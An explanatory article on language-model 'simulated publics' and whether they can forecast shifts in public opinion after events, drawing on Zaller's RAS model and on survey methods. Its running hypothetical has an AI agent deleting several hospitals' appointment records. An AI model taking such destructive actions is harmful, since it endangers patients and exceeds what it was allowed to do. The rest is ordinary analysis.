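# Can simulated publics predict how opinion shifts after events? Language-model respondents and public input into AI governance

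## What is a simulated public, and what counts as public input into AI?

A simulated public is a set of survey answers that a language model produces in place of real people. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and when instructed to, they will fill in a questionnaire as a retired teacher in Ohio might. Researchers have experimented with simulated publics since 2022, and polling companies, start-ups and political campaigns have since become interested, largely because the method is fast and cheap. Most tests compare the simulated answers with a real poll from a single moment. Buyers often want to know whether the method can also predict how opinion moves after an event, which these tests don't measure.

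Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, deletes the appointment records of several hospitals, and the story leads the news for three days. A regulator has until Friday to decide whether to order the product off the market, and the developer is considering withdrawing it first. Both want to know what people will accept after hearing the story. The last proper poll on the subject is two months old, and a vendor offers to provide responses from 1,000 simulated citizens by the next morning.

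### Four ways to build one

The regulator's results would depend a good deal on how the vendor creates its simulated citizens. The oldest method, and still the common one, is the persona prompt, a short text that tells the model whom to answer as. Argyle and colleagues introduced it in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They wrote first-person backstories from the demographic details of real survey participants and gave them to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They called the result "silicon sampling". The reasoning is that a model predicts the next words from the words so far, so a description of a particular sort of person should make the prediction lean towards what that sort of person would say. The paper had drawn more than 1,300 citations by 2025, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

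The backstory usually covers age, race, gender, education, income and party, as Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, describe the practice. An invented example for the hospital case:

> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, work in a dentist's office and usually vote Republican. A survey asks: "Should the government be able to suspend an AI product after a serious incident?" Reply with one word: support, oppose or unsure.

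The model returns one word. The vendor then repeats the question 1,000 times with different profiles, which together match the population on the listed traits. If 580 replies are "support", 310 "oppose" and 110 "unsure", the vendor reports 58, 31 and 11 per cent. These figures are the topline, the share of a whole population giving each answer at one time. The prompt doesn't mention the hospitals, so to include the event the vendor has to add a news summary to every prompt or let the model look the news up. An article from Harvard's Ash Center describes simulated respondents with access to articles from particular outlets, so a simulated conservative and a simulated liberal could in principle receive different accounts of the same incident.

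Digital twins are based on a record of one real person instead of a demographic sketch. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults and had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours. The interviewer asked about the person's life story and then about current social issues, composing follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also answered a long social survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To query a twin, the researchers put that person's transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt, leave out the answer they want to predict, and instruct the model to imitate the person. They can then check the prediction against the person's real answer. Because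 the record dates from the interview, a twin lacks anything the person has heard since, unless the vendor adds it.

In direct estimation, the vendor describes the population, states the question and asks the model for the overall percentages. A single reply might read "61 support, 28 oppose, 11 unsure". *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares this with simulating respondents one at a time and counting their answers, and the two methods can give different results even when the same model does both. A vendor using direct estimation would have a model's estimate of a poll rather than 1,000 simulated citizens, and would have to ask the model again for any breakdown by party or age.

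The remaining method trains a model further on survey data. Kim and Lee used the General Social Survey, which has tracked the opinions of Americans since 1972, and built a system that takes in three things: the wording of a question, the identity of a respondent and the year. A language model whose own settings stay fixed encodes the wording, and a small added layer condenses that into 50 numbers. Another 50 numbers represent the respondent and a further 50 represent the year. These last two sets start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the answers on file. A network combines all 150 numbers into a probability, between 0 and 1, that this respondent would have agreed with this question in that year. The population estimate is then a weighted average,

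share agreeing = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability for respondent i and wᵢ is the survey weight, which corrects for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

Kim and Lee mainly wanted to fill gaps in the historical record. For example, the General Social Survey has asked about a right to same-sex marriage since 2008, and they wanted to estimate how respondents in earlier years would have answered. This can work because those respondents answered many other questions at the time, so the estimates for each year are based on answers people gave that year. Estimates for the week after an incident have no such basis, because nobody has answered any questions yet.

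In a variant, Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. The regulator would face a similar obstacle here, because it would first need a batch of new, real answers to its own question.

### Who sells and studies simulated respondents

Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) lists the pharmacy chain CVS, the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront among Simile's clients. CVS used 400,000 AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth.

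The established pollsters are more cautious. YouGov sells a product called Parallax, which builds twins from the records of its own panel members and pairs them with quick surveys of live people. Those surveys can return results in 30 minutes, so a simulation may not be the only way to meet the regulator's deadline, although a half-hour sample presumably misses people who are slow to open an invitation. Gallup has partnered with Simile and interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel, starting in autumn 2025. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup will not use the resulting agents for its published population estimates.

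Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, says in the center's *Q&A*, "We only interview real people". But Pew does study simulated respondents, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) presents its tests of digital twins. Political campaigns are another likely customer. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team has examined when parties could reasonably use simulated focus groups.

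### Toplines and shifts

The regulator already has a rough idea of the topline from the old poll, but doesn't know the shift, which is the change in an answer share, or in one person's answer, from before the event to after it. A simulation can be good at toplines and still be bad at shifts, even though a shift is only one topline minus another. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Each row gives the percentage who support suspending the product.

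| | Before the incident | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 52 | 56 | +4 |
| Simulation A | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| Simulation B | 54 | 54 | 0 |

Simulation A is ten points too high both times but gets the shift exactly right. Simulation B, which most buyers would prefer because it is within two points of the truth both times, misses the shift completely. The error in a simulated shift equals the error after the event minus the error before it, so a large error cancels out if it stays constant. Two small errors in opposite directions add up and can even reverse the sign of the shift. A simulation that went from 55 to 53 would never be more than three points off, but it would lead the regulator to think support had fallen when it had risen.

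The regulator could also misjudge the shift if the vendor runs Simulation A only once, after the incident. Comparing its 66 per cent with the 52 per cent in the old poll, the regulator would see an apparent rise of 14 points, but 10 of those points are the simulation's standing error. A fair comparison needs the same simulation run with and without the news.

The two tasks also draw on different information. Much of the information needed to predict a topline is in the model's training text, which includes old polls and commentary on what Republicans or young people think. A model could reproduce these existing opinions fairly well and still predict poorly who will notice a news story and whether they will believe it. YouGov makes a similar distinction, saying its own product "cannot replace tracking studies", which are surveys that repeat the same questions over time. Gallup plans to measure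 how quickly its agents' predictions get worse when the agents aren't updated as the world changes.

Individual shifts are even harder to see. If 110 people in every 1,000 move from opposing a suspension to supporting it and 70 move the other way, overall support rises by four points, although 180 people have changed their minds. Direct estimation does not identify those 180 people. A set of twins yields a prediction for each person, but checking those predictions requires asking the same people again after the event.

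### What public input into AI has looked like

Public input means views gathered from real people, through surveys, assemblies or consultations, to inform or bind a decision. Much ordinary polling about AI does not count, because no decision depends on it. The exercises that do count are few and recent, and AI developers paid for or ran several of them.

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on democratic methods for AI, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a grader model applies when choosing the better of two responses. Its employees had compiled the existing list. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. According to Anthropic's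 *Collective Constitutional AI*, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation cut the statements to 275. The organisers then merged duplicates, kept the statements that had support in both of the opinion groups Polis identified, and reworded them to suit the training method.

About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small research model on it and compared this with a matching model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and otherwise performed about the same. The exercise therefore changed a model's behaviour, though the model was experimental. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) later described the work in the paper *Collective Constitutional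 AI*.

The organisers admitted only people who said they had recently both discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news articles about it, because participants in pilots without that filter were confused and wrote off-topic statements. This was real public input, but it came only from people already paying attention to generative AI, which matters for any comparison with simulations.

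OpenAI took a more exploratory approach. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), published that May, offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the ten winning teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". Some of that change may be noise, since people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. OpenAI took it as a reason to think about how often such exercises should run. In one team's sessions, an average of 85 per cent of participants backed a clause calling for regular updates to whatever policy was chosen. The grants changed no rule for ChatGPT, but they led OpenAI to set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems.

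Two years later, that work reached the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each prompt and explaining their choices. A model ranked the same responses by the text of the Spec, and the researchers used the differences between its rankings and the participants' to propose amendments. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

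Participants never voted on the final wording, and one of the two procedures for drafting proposals was fully automated. In that procedure, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and tested them against the ranking model. Real public input therefore already goes through a fair amount of processing to infer what people meant, which OpenAI lists as a concern for legitimacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names collective alignment as something the company continues to invest in.

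The Global Dialogues come closest to a regular survey. The Collective Intelligence Project launched them at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and ran six that year, with over 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. Participants weigh trade-offs and disagreements before they answer, so the results are not quite comparable with a snap poll. In one finding, 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the results to question their assumptions and decide what to test in models. This is the organiser's own account, and the influence it describes is on agendas and hard to trace to a particular decision. The data are open to anyone, according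 to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*.

For 2026, the organisation planned to make the dialogues permanent and add longitudinal panels, which question the same people repeatedly. It has also used the dialogue data to build a test of digital twins, which checks whether models reproduce, distort or erase the views of different groups. The panels are more relevant to the regulator because they could show who changed their mind and when. But with six rounds a year, about two months apart, the next round may not come before the decision due on Friday.

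## How do events change public opinion?

Very few of the people who answer a poll about the hospital incident will have lost an appointment. Most will know about it from the news, a politician's reaction or a friend who remembers only part of the story, and some won't have heard of it. To predict how opinion will shift, a forecaster has to work out who hears the story and how they interpret it.

Much of the political science on opinion change starts from the Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS) model in John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, call it the most influential theory of opinion formation, although it did poorly in their own test. Researchers still build on it. *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (Diermeier and Schnabel, 2025), for example, uses it as the basis for a mathematical theory that also covers media slant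 and polarization.

### From a message to a survey answer

Zaller's account begins with elites, meaning politicians, officials, journalists, experts and others whose views get wide coverage. Their messages include arguments, such as "the agent could delete records because nobody had to approve its actions", and elite cues, which are signals from prominent figures about what position to take, such as "the governor wants this product off the market". A typical news story contains both.

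Zaller uses "reception" to mean both coming across a message and understanding it. Whether someone receives a message depends mostly on their political awareness, which is how much attention they pay to politics and how much of it they understand. Someone who sees a headline about "agentic deletion" but doesn't know what the words mean hasn't received the message.

Acceptance is the step in which a person adopts the message as their own view. It depends on their predispositions, meaning their stable values, interests and party attachments. But people can reject a message for clashing with their values only if they notice the clash. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory's axioms, resistance requires "the contextual information necessary to perceive a relationship" between message and predispositions. Imagine two Republicans who both dislike government interference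 in business. One follows politics closely, recognises the call for a suspension as the sort of thing her party opposes, and dismisses it. The other rarely watches the news, catches ten seconds of the story and thinks a suspension sounds sensible, without connecting it to their dislike of interference.

The remaining step happens in the survey interview. According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), most people don't carry a finished opinion around with them. They have a collection of partly conflicting ideas about an issue, and a question brings a few of these to mind, especially ones that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent. In the simplest version, if S of the ideas that come to mind favour a suspension and O oppose it, the chance of answering "support" is

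S / (S + O).

A person with three ideas for and three against has a 50 per cent chance of saying "support". If the hospital story adds an idea in favour, the chance rises to 4/7, or 57 per cent. So the same person can give different answers in two interviews without having changed their mind, and a poll can move a few points because a story is fresh.

### A worked example

Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces the central equation from Zaller's book:

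Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception).

Pr means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given that". So the probability that a message changes someone's opinion is the probability that they receive it, multiplied by the probability that they accept it if they do. Each part needs an equation of its own. A simple choice is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

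Pr(reception) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁W))

Pr(acceptance | reception) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ − b₁W + b₂P)).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, W is the person's political awareness and P is how far their predispositions favour the message. The other letters are numbers researchers estimate from survey data. A loud, widely covered message has a high a₀, and a₁ measures how much awareness helps a person receive it. A credible message has a high b₀, and b₂ measures how much predispositions matter. b₁ measures how much awareness adds to resistance, and is large for people whose values conflict with the message and close to zero for people it suits.

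This example divides people who oppose a suspension, and whose values conflict with one, into three equal groups by awareness. The probabilities are invented.

| Awareness | Reception | Acceptance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The middle group moves most. Its members follow the news enough to have a fair chance of hearing the story, but not so closely that they have a reason from their party to dismiss it. The least aware would mostly accept the message, but four in five of them never receive it. Nearly all of the most aware receive it and then reject it. On average, about 20 per cent of opponents across the three groups change their minds. If opponents make up 48 per cent of the public, overall support rises by 48 × 0.20, or nearly 10 points, provided nobody moves the other way.

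Heavy coverage can make the least aware group, rather than the middle one, the most likely to change. If the story dominates the news for weeks, reception might rise to 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99 for the least, middle and most aware groups. With acceptance unchanged, their probabilities of change become 0.56, 0.48 and 0.15. Who changes their mind after an event can therefore depend on how much coverage it gets, which a forecaster may not know on the first morning.

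If the vendor pastes a news summary into every persona prompt, it in effect sets reception at 1 for everyone. The average probability of change then equals the average acceptance, about 0.48, and the predicted rise in the topline is 23 points instead of 10. Most of the excess comes from low-awareness people who actually missed the story.

### When leaders agree and when they fight

The people in the table had a reason to resist, but when leaders of every party support the same position, even people who follow politics closely hear nothing from their own side that would lead them to reject it. If acceptance is 0.80 in all three groups, the probabilities of change are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.76. The most aware people are then the most likely to change, whatever their party. Zaller calls this the mainstream pattern.

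If one party's leaders demand a suspension and the other's call it an overreaction, highly aware supporters of both parties hear both messages, accept their own side's and reject the other. The two groups of supporters move apart, while less aware people move less and in less predictable directions. This polarization pattern may barely change the overall result, because the two groups' movements offset each other. A forecast of no change would then look accurate even though it missed both shifts.

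Zaller (1991) developed the version with two opposing messages and applied it to the Vietnam War. In August 1964 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorise military force, and the mainstream message favoured the war. Over the next two years, a less prominent antiwar message also began to circulate. Zaller (2012), reassessing the book twenty years on in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, highlights how liberals' views changed between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because they mostly received the more prominent pro-war message. Highly informed liberals turned against it because they also received the antiwar message, which suited their values.

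This crossover is better evidence than ordinary polarization would be. If well-informed liberals and conservatives had just drifted steadily apart, each side might have thought the matter through and reached its own conclusion. That explanation fits less well when people with similar values move in opposite directions at the same time, depending on how closely they follow the news.

The same essay gives the federal budget deficit as an example. In December 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to consider it very important. Four years later, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more worried. Both times, the gap between the parties was widest among the best informed. People may have been repeating what their leaders said, which is a simpler explanation than supposing that each deficit deserved more concern from the party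 out of power.

### Do people really follow their leaders?

Voters may share their party's position because they followed the party, because they picked a party they already agreed with, or because the party adopted a position its voters already held. Agreement alone doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have tried to separate them in several ways.

Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used the fact that Donald Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, including the minimum wage, abortion, guns and health care. Some participants gave their opinions after reading that Trump supported the liberal position, others after reading that he supported the conservative one, and a control group without any mention of him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people with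 little political knowledge were the most likely to follow Trump's position in either direction, whereas a Republican who judged policies by conservative principles should have followed him only in the conservative direction. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope also found a similar but weaker effect among Democrats who read about Obama's positions.

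People with little political knowledge were among the most responsive in Barber and Pope's experiment, whereas the least aware hardly moved in the worked example. The results differ because Barber and Pope gave the cue to everyone in the treatment groups. Nearly everyone received it, so the remaining differences were in acceptance, which is highest among the least aware. An experiment of this sort shows how people respond to a message once they have it, so its effect size is not a forecast of what happens when the same message competes with other news.

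The Danish Liberal Party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed the same people in five waves around the reversals (*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, 2021). Supporters' opinions moved quickly and substantially towards the party's new position, even where it conflicted with what they had thought before. This rules out the explanation that they had chosen the party because they agreed with it on these issues. The participants also had to hear about the change in the ordinary way, whereas most earlier studies had relied on somewhat artificial experiments (Aarhus University, *When parties change their position, voters follow*).

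The same two political scientists also tested whether people's own finances limit cue-taking. *Party over Pocketbook* describes an experiment on a policy in which citizens had a major personal stake. Party cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier work, but they did not lead people to go against their self-interest. For the hospital case, this would suggest treating a patient who depends on the affected clinic differently from a voter who only sees the story on television.

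Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses surveys that interviewed the same American voters repeatedly to see whether they chose a candidate before they agreed with the candidate's policies. Zaller calls the result perhaps the most ironclad evidence to date that presidents and candidates can bring ordinary partisans round to their positions on major issues. But Lenz also found that voters gave these new opinions little weight when they voted. A regulator who sees support for a suspension jump in the polls after a popular politician endorses it might therefore mistake the jump for strong public demand, when many of the new supporters wouldn't mind much if the politician said the opposite next week.

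For wars, the main competing explanation is that people respond to events themselves. Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) examines whether support for a war follows the number of casualties or what political leaders say. Using opinion data from the Second World War to Iraq, Berinsky found that leaders' cues mattered more, consistent with Zaller's account. If the same holds for an AI incident, a forecaster would learn less from the number of hospitals that lost their records than from the reactions of party leaders.

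### When leaders follow the public

Zaller has become more doubtful about how much the cue evidence explains. Leaders choose their cues partly by guessing what voters will accept, so some of what looks like leadership is anticipation. John F. Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he would lose re-election if he gave it up to the Communists. Polls at the time didn't show such a deep commitment among voters. Kennedy was worried about what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, the opinion that people will hold later, once a policy has had its effects and opponents have attacked it. Similarly, some Democratic leaders held back from opposing the Iraq War because they feared their supporters wouldn't follow them. Studies that look only at the cues leaders gave leave out the cues they withheld because they feared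 how voters would react.

On some issues people also keep their opinions and change leaders. Abortion is the standard example, and Zaller cites a study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997. Attitudes to abortion were nearly as stable as party attachment, with a correlation between a person's earlier and later position of 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else.) Over the same period, the correlation between abortion attitudes and party attachment rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Some people had adopted their party's view of abortion, while others, especially well-informed people who cared a lot about the issue, had switched to the party that shared their view.

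In a simulation with fixed personas, a respondent described as "a Republican" remains one whatever Republican leaders say. Few people change party over a single incident, so this matters little for a forecast covering a few days, but it would matter more for one covering ten years.

### Does awareness decide who moves?

Barber and Pope's experiment and the Danish panel support the idea that people take cues, but they are weaker evidence for the role Zaller gives to awareness. Dobrzynska and Blais tested that role using the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The governing Conservatives supported the agreement, and the two main opposition parties opposed it. Interviewers for the election survey questioned about 80 people a day during the 47-day campaign, 3,609 in all.

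Reception worked roughly as Zaller had proposed. In the most aware third, 65 per cent could identify where the parties stood on relations with the United States, compared with 30 per cent in the least aware third, and predispositions made no difference to this. Acceptance did not work as he had proposed. Among people who knew the parties' positions, predispositions strongly influenced opinion on the agreement, but no more strongly among the highly aware than among everyone else. Among people predisposed against free trade, the estimated probability of supporting the agreement fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and by 0.55 for the most aware.

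Defenders of the model can reply that the debate was so intense that even inattentive voters knew which side was theirs. Dobrzynska and Blais concede that this is a fair point. But the model's predictions then depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and nobody has a clear way to measure either in advance. After the fact, one can usually find a description of the campaign that fits the result. This is a bigger problem for forecasters than for historians, because forecasters have to commit to a number before they see the poll.

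Enns goes further and argues that awareness makes little difference to people's opinions. Suppose the news carries 20 messages for a policy and 10 against. A highly aware person who receives 90% of them gets 18 for and 9 against. An unaware person who receives 10% gets 2 for and 1 against. Both have received two-thirds in favour. If opinions respond to the balance of messages and not to their number, both people should reach the same opinion, and their opinions should shift together when the balance of the news changes.

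Enns checked this against approval of the president's handling of Vietnam, preferences on defence spending from 1973 to 1989 and attitudes to welfare from 1973 to 2004. In each case, the most and least informed parts of the public changed their views at the same time and in the same direction. This seems to contradict Zaller's findings on Vietnam, but Enns compares whole education groups, while Zaller first separates liberals from conservatives. If well-informed liberals and conservatives move in opposite directions, much of that movement can cancel out within an education group. The survey questions also differ, and a person could disapprove of the president's handling of the war because they thought it too timid.

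Enns's argument also assumes that the balance of coverage shifts in the same direction across news sources. Enns gives good reasons to expect this for casualties and unemployment figures, which every outlet has to report. The assumption is less safe when people get news from personalised feeds, or when one outlet treats the hospital incident as a scandal and another doesn't cover it.

### Arguments against cues

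Other critics of the cue account think people pay more attention to the substance of a policy than it allows. In experiments John Bullock reported in 2011, participants read a reasonably detailed description of a health policy along with the parties' positions on it. The details affected their views at least as much as the party positions did. On this view, people rely on cues mainly when they have little other information. The shift after the hospital incident would then depend on what the agent did and what a suspension would involve, as long as the coverage explains these things, which much of it won't. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to legal immigration, summarises earlier research which found that cues are more effective when an issue is complex or people know little about it, and both conditions are common in stories about AI.

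A larger experiment suggests that people use both arguments and party leaders' cues. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* covers 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposite position. The leaders' cues changed attitudes, often more than the messages did, but they didn't make the messages less effective. For example, if an argument moves people four points towards a suspension and their leader's opposition moves them six points away, the net effect is a two-point fall instead of a six-point one. This is evidence against the idea that a leader's signal causes partisans to stop listening to arguments. It would also make forecasting easier, because one could estimate the two effects separately and add them.

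In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues that groups that start far apart respond to new information in much the same way. Coppock (2016), a dissertation the book builds on, assembled many survey experiments on subjects including immigration, the death penalty and the views of expert economists. The typical effect was small, in the direction of the information, and similar for people who had started on opposite sides. If support for a suspension stands at 70 per cent among Democrats and 40 per cent among Republicans, a persuasive report might raise it to 74 and 44. Someone who looked only at the gap between the parties, which is still 30 points, could wrongly conclude that neither had moved.

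In Zaller's model, whether people accept a message depends on their predispositions, which suggests a bigger difference between the groups than Coppock found. The disagreement is smaller given what people read in Coppock's experiments. Much of it was information without a party leader's name attached, and Zaller's resistance axiom predicts little resistance when people can't tell which side a message comes from. A technical report on the incident might therefore move everyone slightly, while the same findings in a party leader's speech might move the parties apart. A forecaster who has only the report's text lacks important information about who will present its findings.

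### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops calling once it has warmed up. In symbols,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they think they have, and R is their demand for more. When the government spends more on defence, for instance, P goes up, and fewer people tell pollsters that it should spend more.

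Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, the average person wants AI rules at 60 and believes they are currently at 45, so the demand for stricter rules is 15. The hospital story raises the level people want to 65, and the demand to 20. On Friday the regulator suspends the product and announces inspections for similar ones, which people see as raising the current level to 62, so demand drops to 3. A poll the following week would show much less support for "stricter regulation of AI" than before the incident, although people now want stricter rules than they did then.

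This can happen even when people follow a leader, because the two effects can appear in answers to different questions. A cue from a trusted politician can raise support for a particular policy when the question is "Do you support the suspension?" But people answer "Should the government do more to regulate AI?" by comparison with the present, so support can fall as soon as the government does something. A simulation that treats both questions as measures of a single attitude towards regulation would get one of them wrong. The fall in support also requires people to notice what the government has done, so it depends on reception as much as a response to the original story does.

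### Rallies and how they fade

Support for a country's leader jumps during some crises, especially wars. Political scientists call this a rally round the flag. In Zaller's model, a rally can happen because opposition politicians hold back their criticism, so the public temporarily hears only one side. A surge of patriotism or fear would also produce a jump. The two explanations differ mainly on timing. If elite unity causes the rally, support should fall only when opposition politicians resume their criticism, even if the crisis ends sooner.

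The Gulf War of 1991 produced a large and lasting rally in the United States. In *The Media and the Gulf War*, Allen, O'Loughlin and colleagues attribute it partly to how the media presented the war and partly to a spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in a minority keep their views to themselves. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is and discourages others from speaking. If this is right, some of the measured support reflected reluctance to disagree, and polls overstated how many people had changed their minds.

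*Conflict and Public Opinion* reports on 167 residents of New Castle County, Delaware, whom researchers interviewed during the war and again a year later. By the second interview, support for the war had declined significantly, and so had confidence in the president, Congress and the military. Hostility towards antiwar protesters had also diminished. The sample is small and local, and two interviews can't show when during the year support fell. But because the researchers interviewed the same people both times, a change in who was interviewed can't explain the fall.

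Even without a rally, the sampling step in Zaller's model gives a reason to expect shifts to shrink. The person in the earlier example has three ideas on each side and then accepts one more in favour of a suspension. While the story is fresh, the new idea comes to mind more easily. If it counts double, the chance of a "support" answer is 5/8, or 63 per cent. After a few weeks it counts the same as the others, and the chance falls to 57 per cent. If the person forgets the story altogether, the chance returns to 50 per cent, even though nobody has argued them out of their view. A poll taken on the third day of heavy coverage is therefore likely to catch the shift near its peak, which is also when a regulator or a company is most likely to commission one.

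### What decides the size of a shift

For the regulator's question, a forecaster needs to know or guess four things.

- Who hears the story. This means the share of people who have received it by the day of the poll, at each level of awareness. Audience figures give a rough idea, and a quick survey can simply ask people what they have heard.
- Whom they hear it from. On the first morning, most politicians haven't yet said anything about the incident. Any forecast of the public's reaction therefore contains a forecast of what leaders will say, and an error there can reverse the direction of the shift within a party.
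- What they already hold. Party, values and earlier opinions affect which messages people accept, and a personal stake can limit how far they follow a cue. Old polls already cover much of this.
- How long the change lasts. The regulator needs a date as well as a number. Four points on Friday could be one point by the following month, or could grow if party leaders take up the issue, and a suspension may still be in force when either happens.

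## What would count as predicting a shift?

Suppose the vendor tells the regulator that support for a suspension will rise. That forecast would be correct whether support rose by one point or fifteen, and whether the rise lasted a week or a year. A forecast that anyone can test gives the direction and size of the shift, the groups whose opinions will change, and at least one date. For example, the vendor could predict that support on Friday will be 4 points higher than it would have been without the incident, 7 points higher among Democrats and 1 point higher among Republicans, and that half of the rise will be gone in a month.

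A rise in support since the last poll can include change that would have happened without the incident. The last poll is two months old, so if support was already growing by a point a month, 2 points of the rise in a new poll have nothing to do with the hospitals. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, define an event's effect on a person as the answer that person would truthfully give now, minus the answer they would have given if the event hadn't happened. The definition covers people who never noticed the event, for whom the effect may be zero, so it suits a regulator who has to answer to the whole public. Running a simulation with and without the news estimates this effect, whereas two polls measure change over time. Anyone who scores the simulation against the polls has to assume, or show, that nothing else moved opinion between them.

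### Measuring the real shift

The usual way to measure a change in opinion is to put the same question to a new sample, which researchers call a repeated cross-section. Bertoli and colleagues identify four ways this comparison can go wrong. Different sorts of people may answer the second poll. Another event, such as the launch of a popular new chatbot, may have happened between the polls. Some people may have seen the event coming and changed their minds before the first poll. And people may answer less honestly afterwards, for instance because criticising AI agents has become the respectable view. Pollsters often set quotas so that both samples contain the same number of women or young people, but quotas can increase the total error, for example if the people a quota leaves out had errors that offset those of the people it keeps in.

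The two polls also need the same wording and method, and preferably the same pollster. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' daily forecasts of how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with five polls from the 2024 campaign. Three polls covered all adults, one registered voters and one likely voters, and some were conducted online and others by phone. These polls are enough to show that all nine model set-ups overestimated Harris's favourability, typically by 10 to 15 points. But any change between the July and October polls would mix real movement in opinion with differences between pollsters, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the models can predict shifts.

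A panel interviews the same people twice, which avoids the problem of a changing sample and can show who changed their minds. But the first interview can affect answers in the second. People who remember what they said on Monday may repeat it on Friday to appear consistent, which makes the measured shift too small. Others may form an opinion only because a pollster asked for one. A longer gap between interviews weakens these effects but gives other events more time to change opinions.

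### When an event interrupts a survey

Sometimes an unexpected event happens while a survey is under way. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes how researchers then treat people who answered before the event as the control group and people who answered after it as the treatment group. If the hospital story broke on the sixth day of a ten-day survey, the estimated shift would be the average answer after the news minus the average answer before it.

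One of the two assumptions this requires is excludability, which means that the date of an interview affects the answers only through the event. It fails if another big story breaks in the same week, or if opinion was already drifting. Reactions to the event also complicate the estimate. A governor may give a speech about the hospitals within hours, and the survey then measures the combined effect of the incident and the speech. A similar incident next year could produce a different shift if politicians respond to it differently.

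Temporal ignorability means that, apart from any effect of the event, people's opinions are unrelated to whether they are interviewed before or after it. It fails when interviewers work through one region after another, or when retired people answer the first call and busy people answer only the fifth. The event can also change who agrees to take part.

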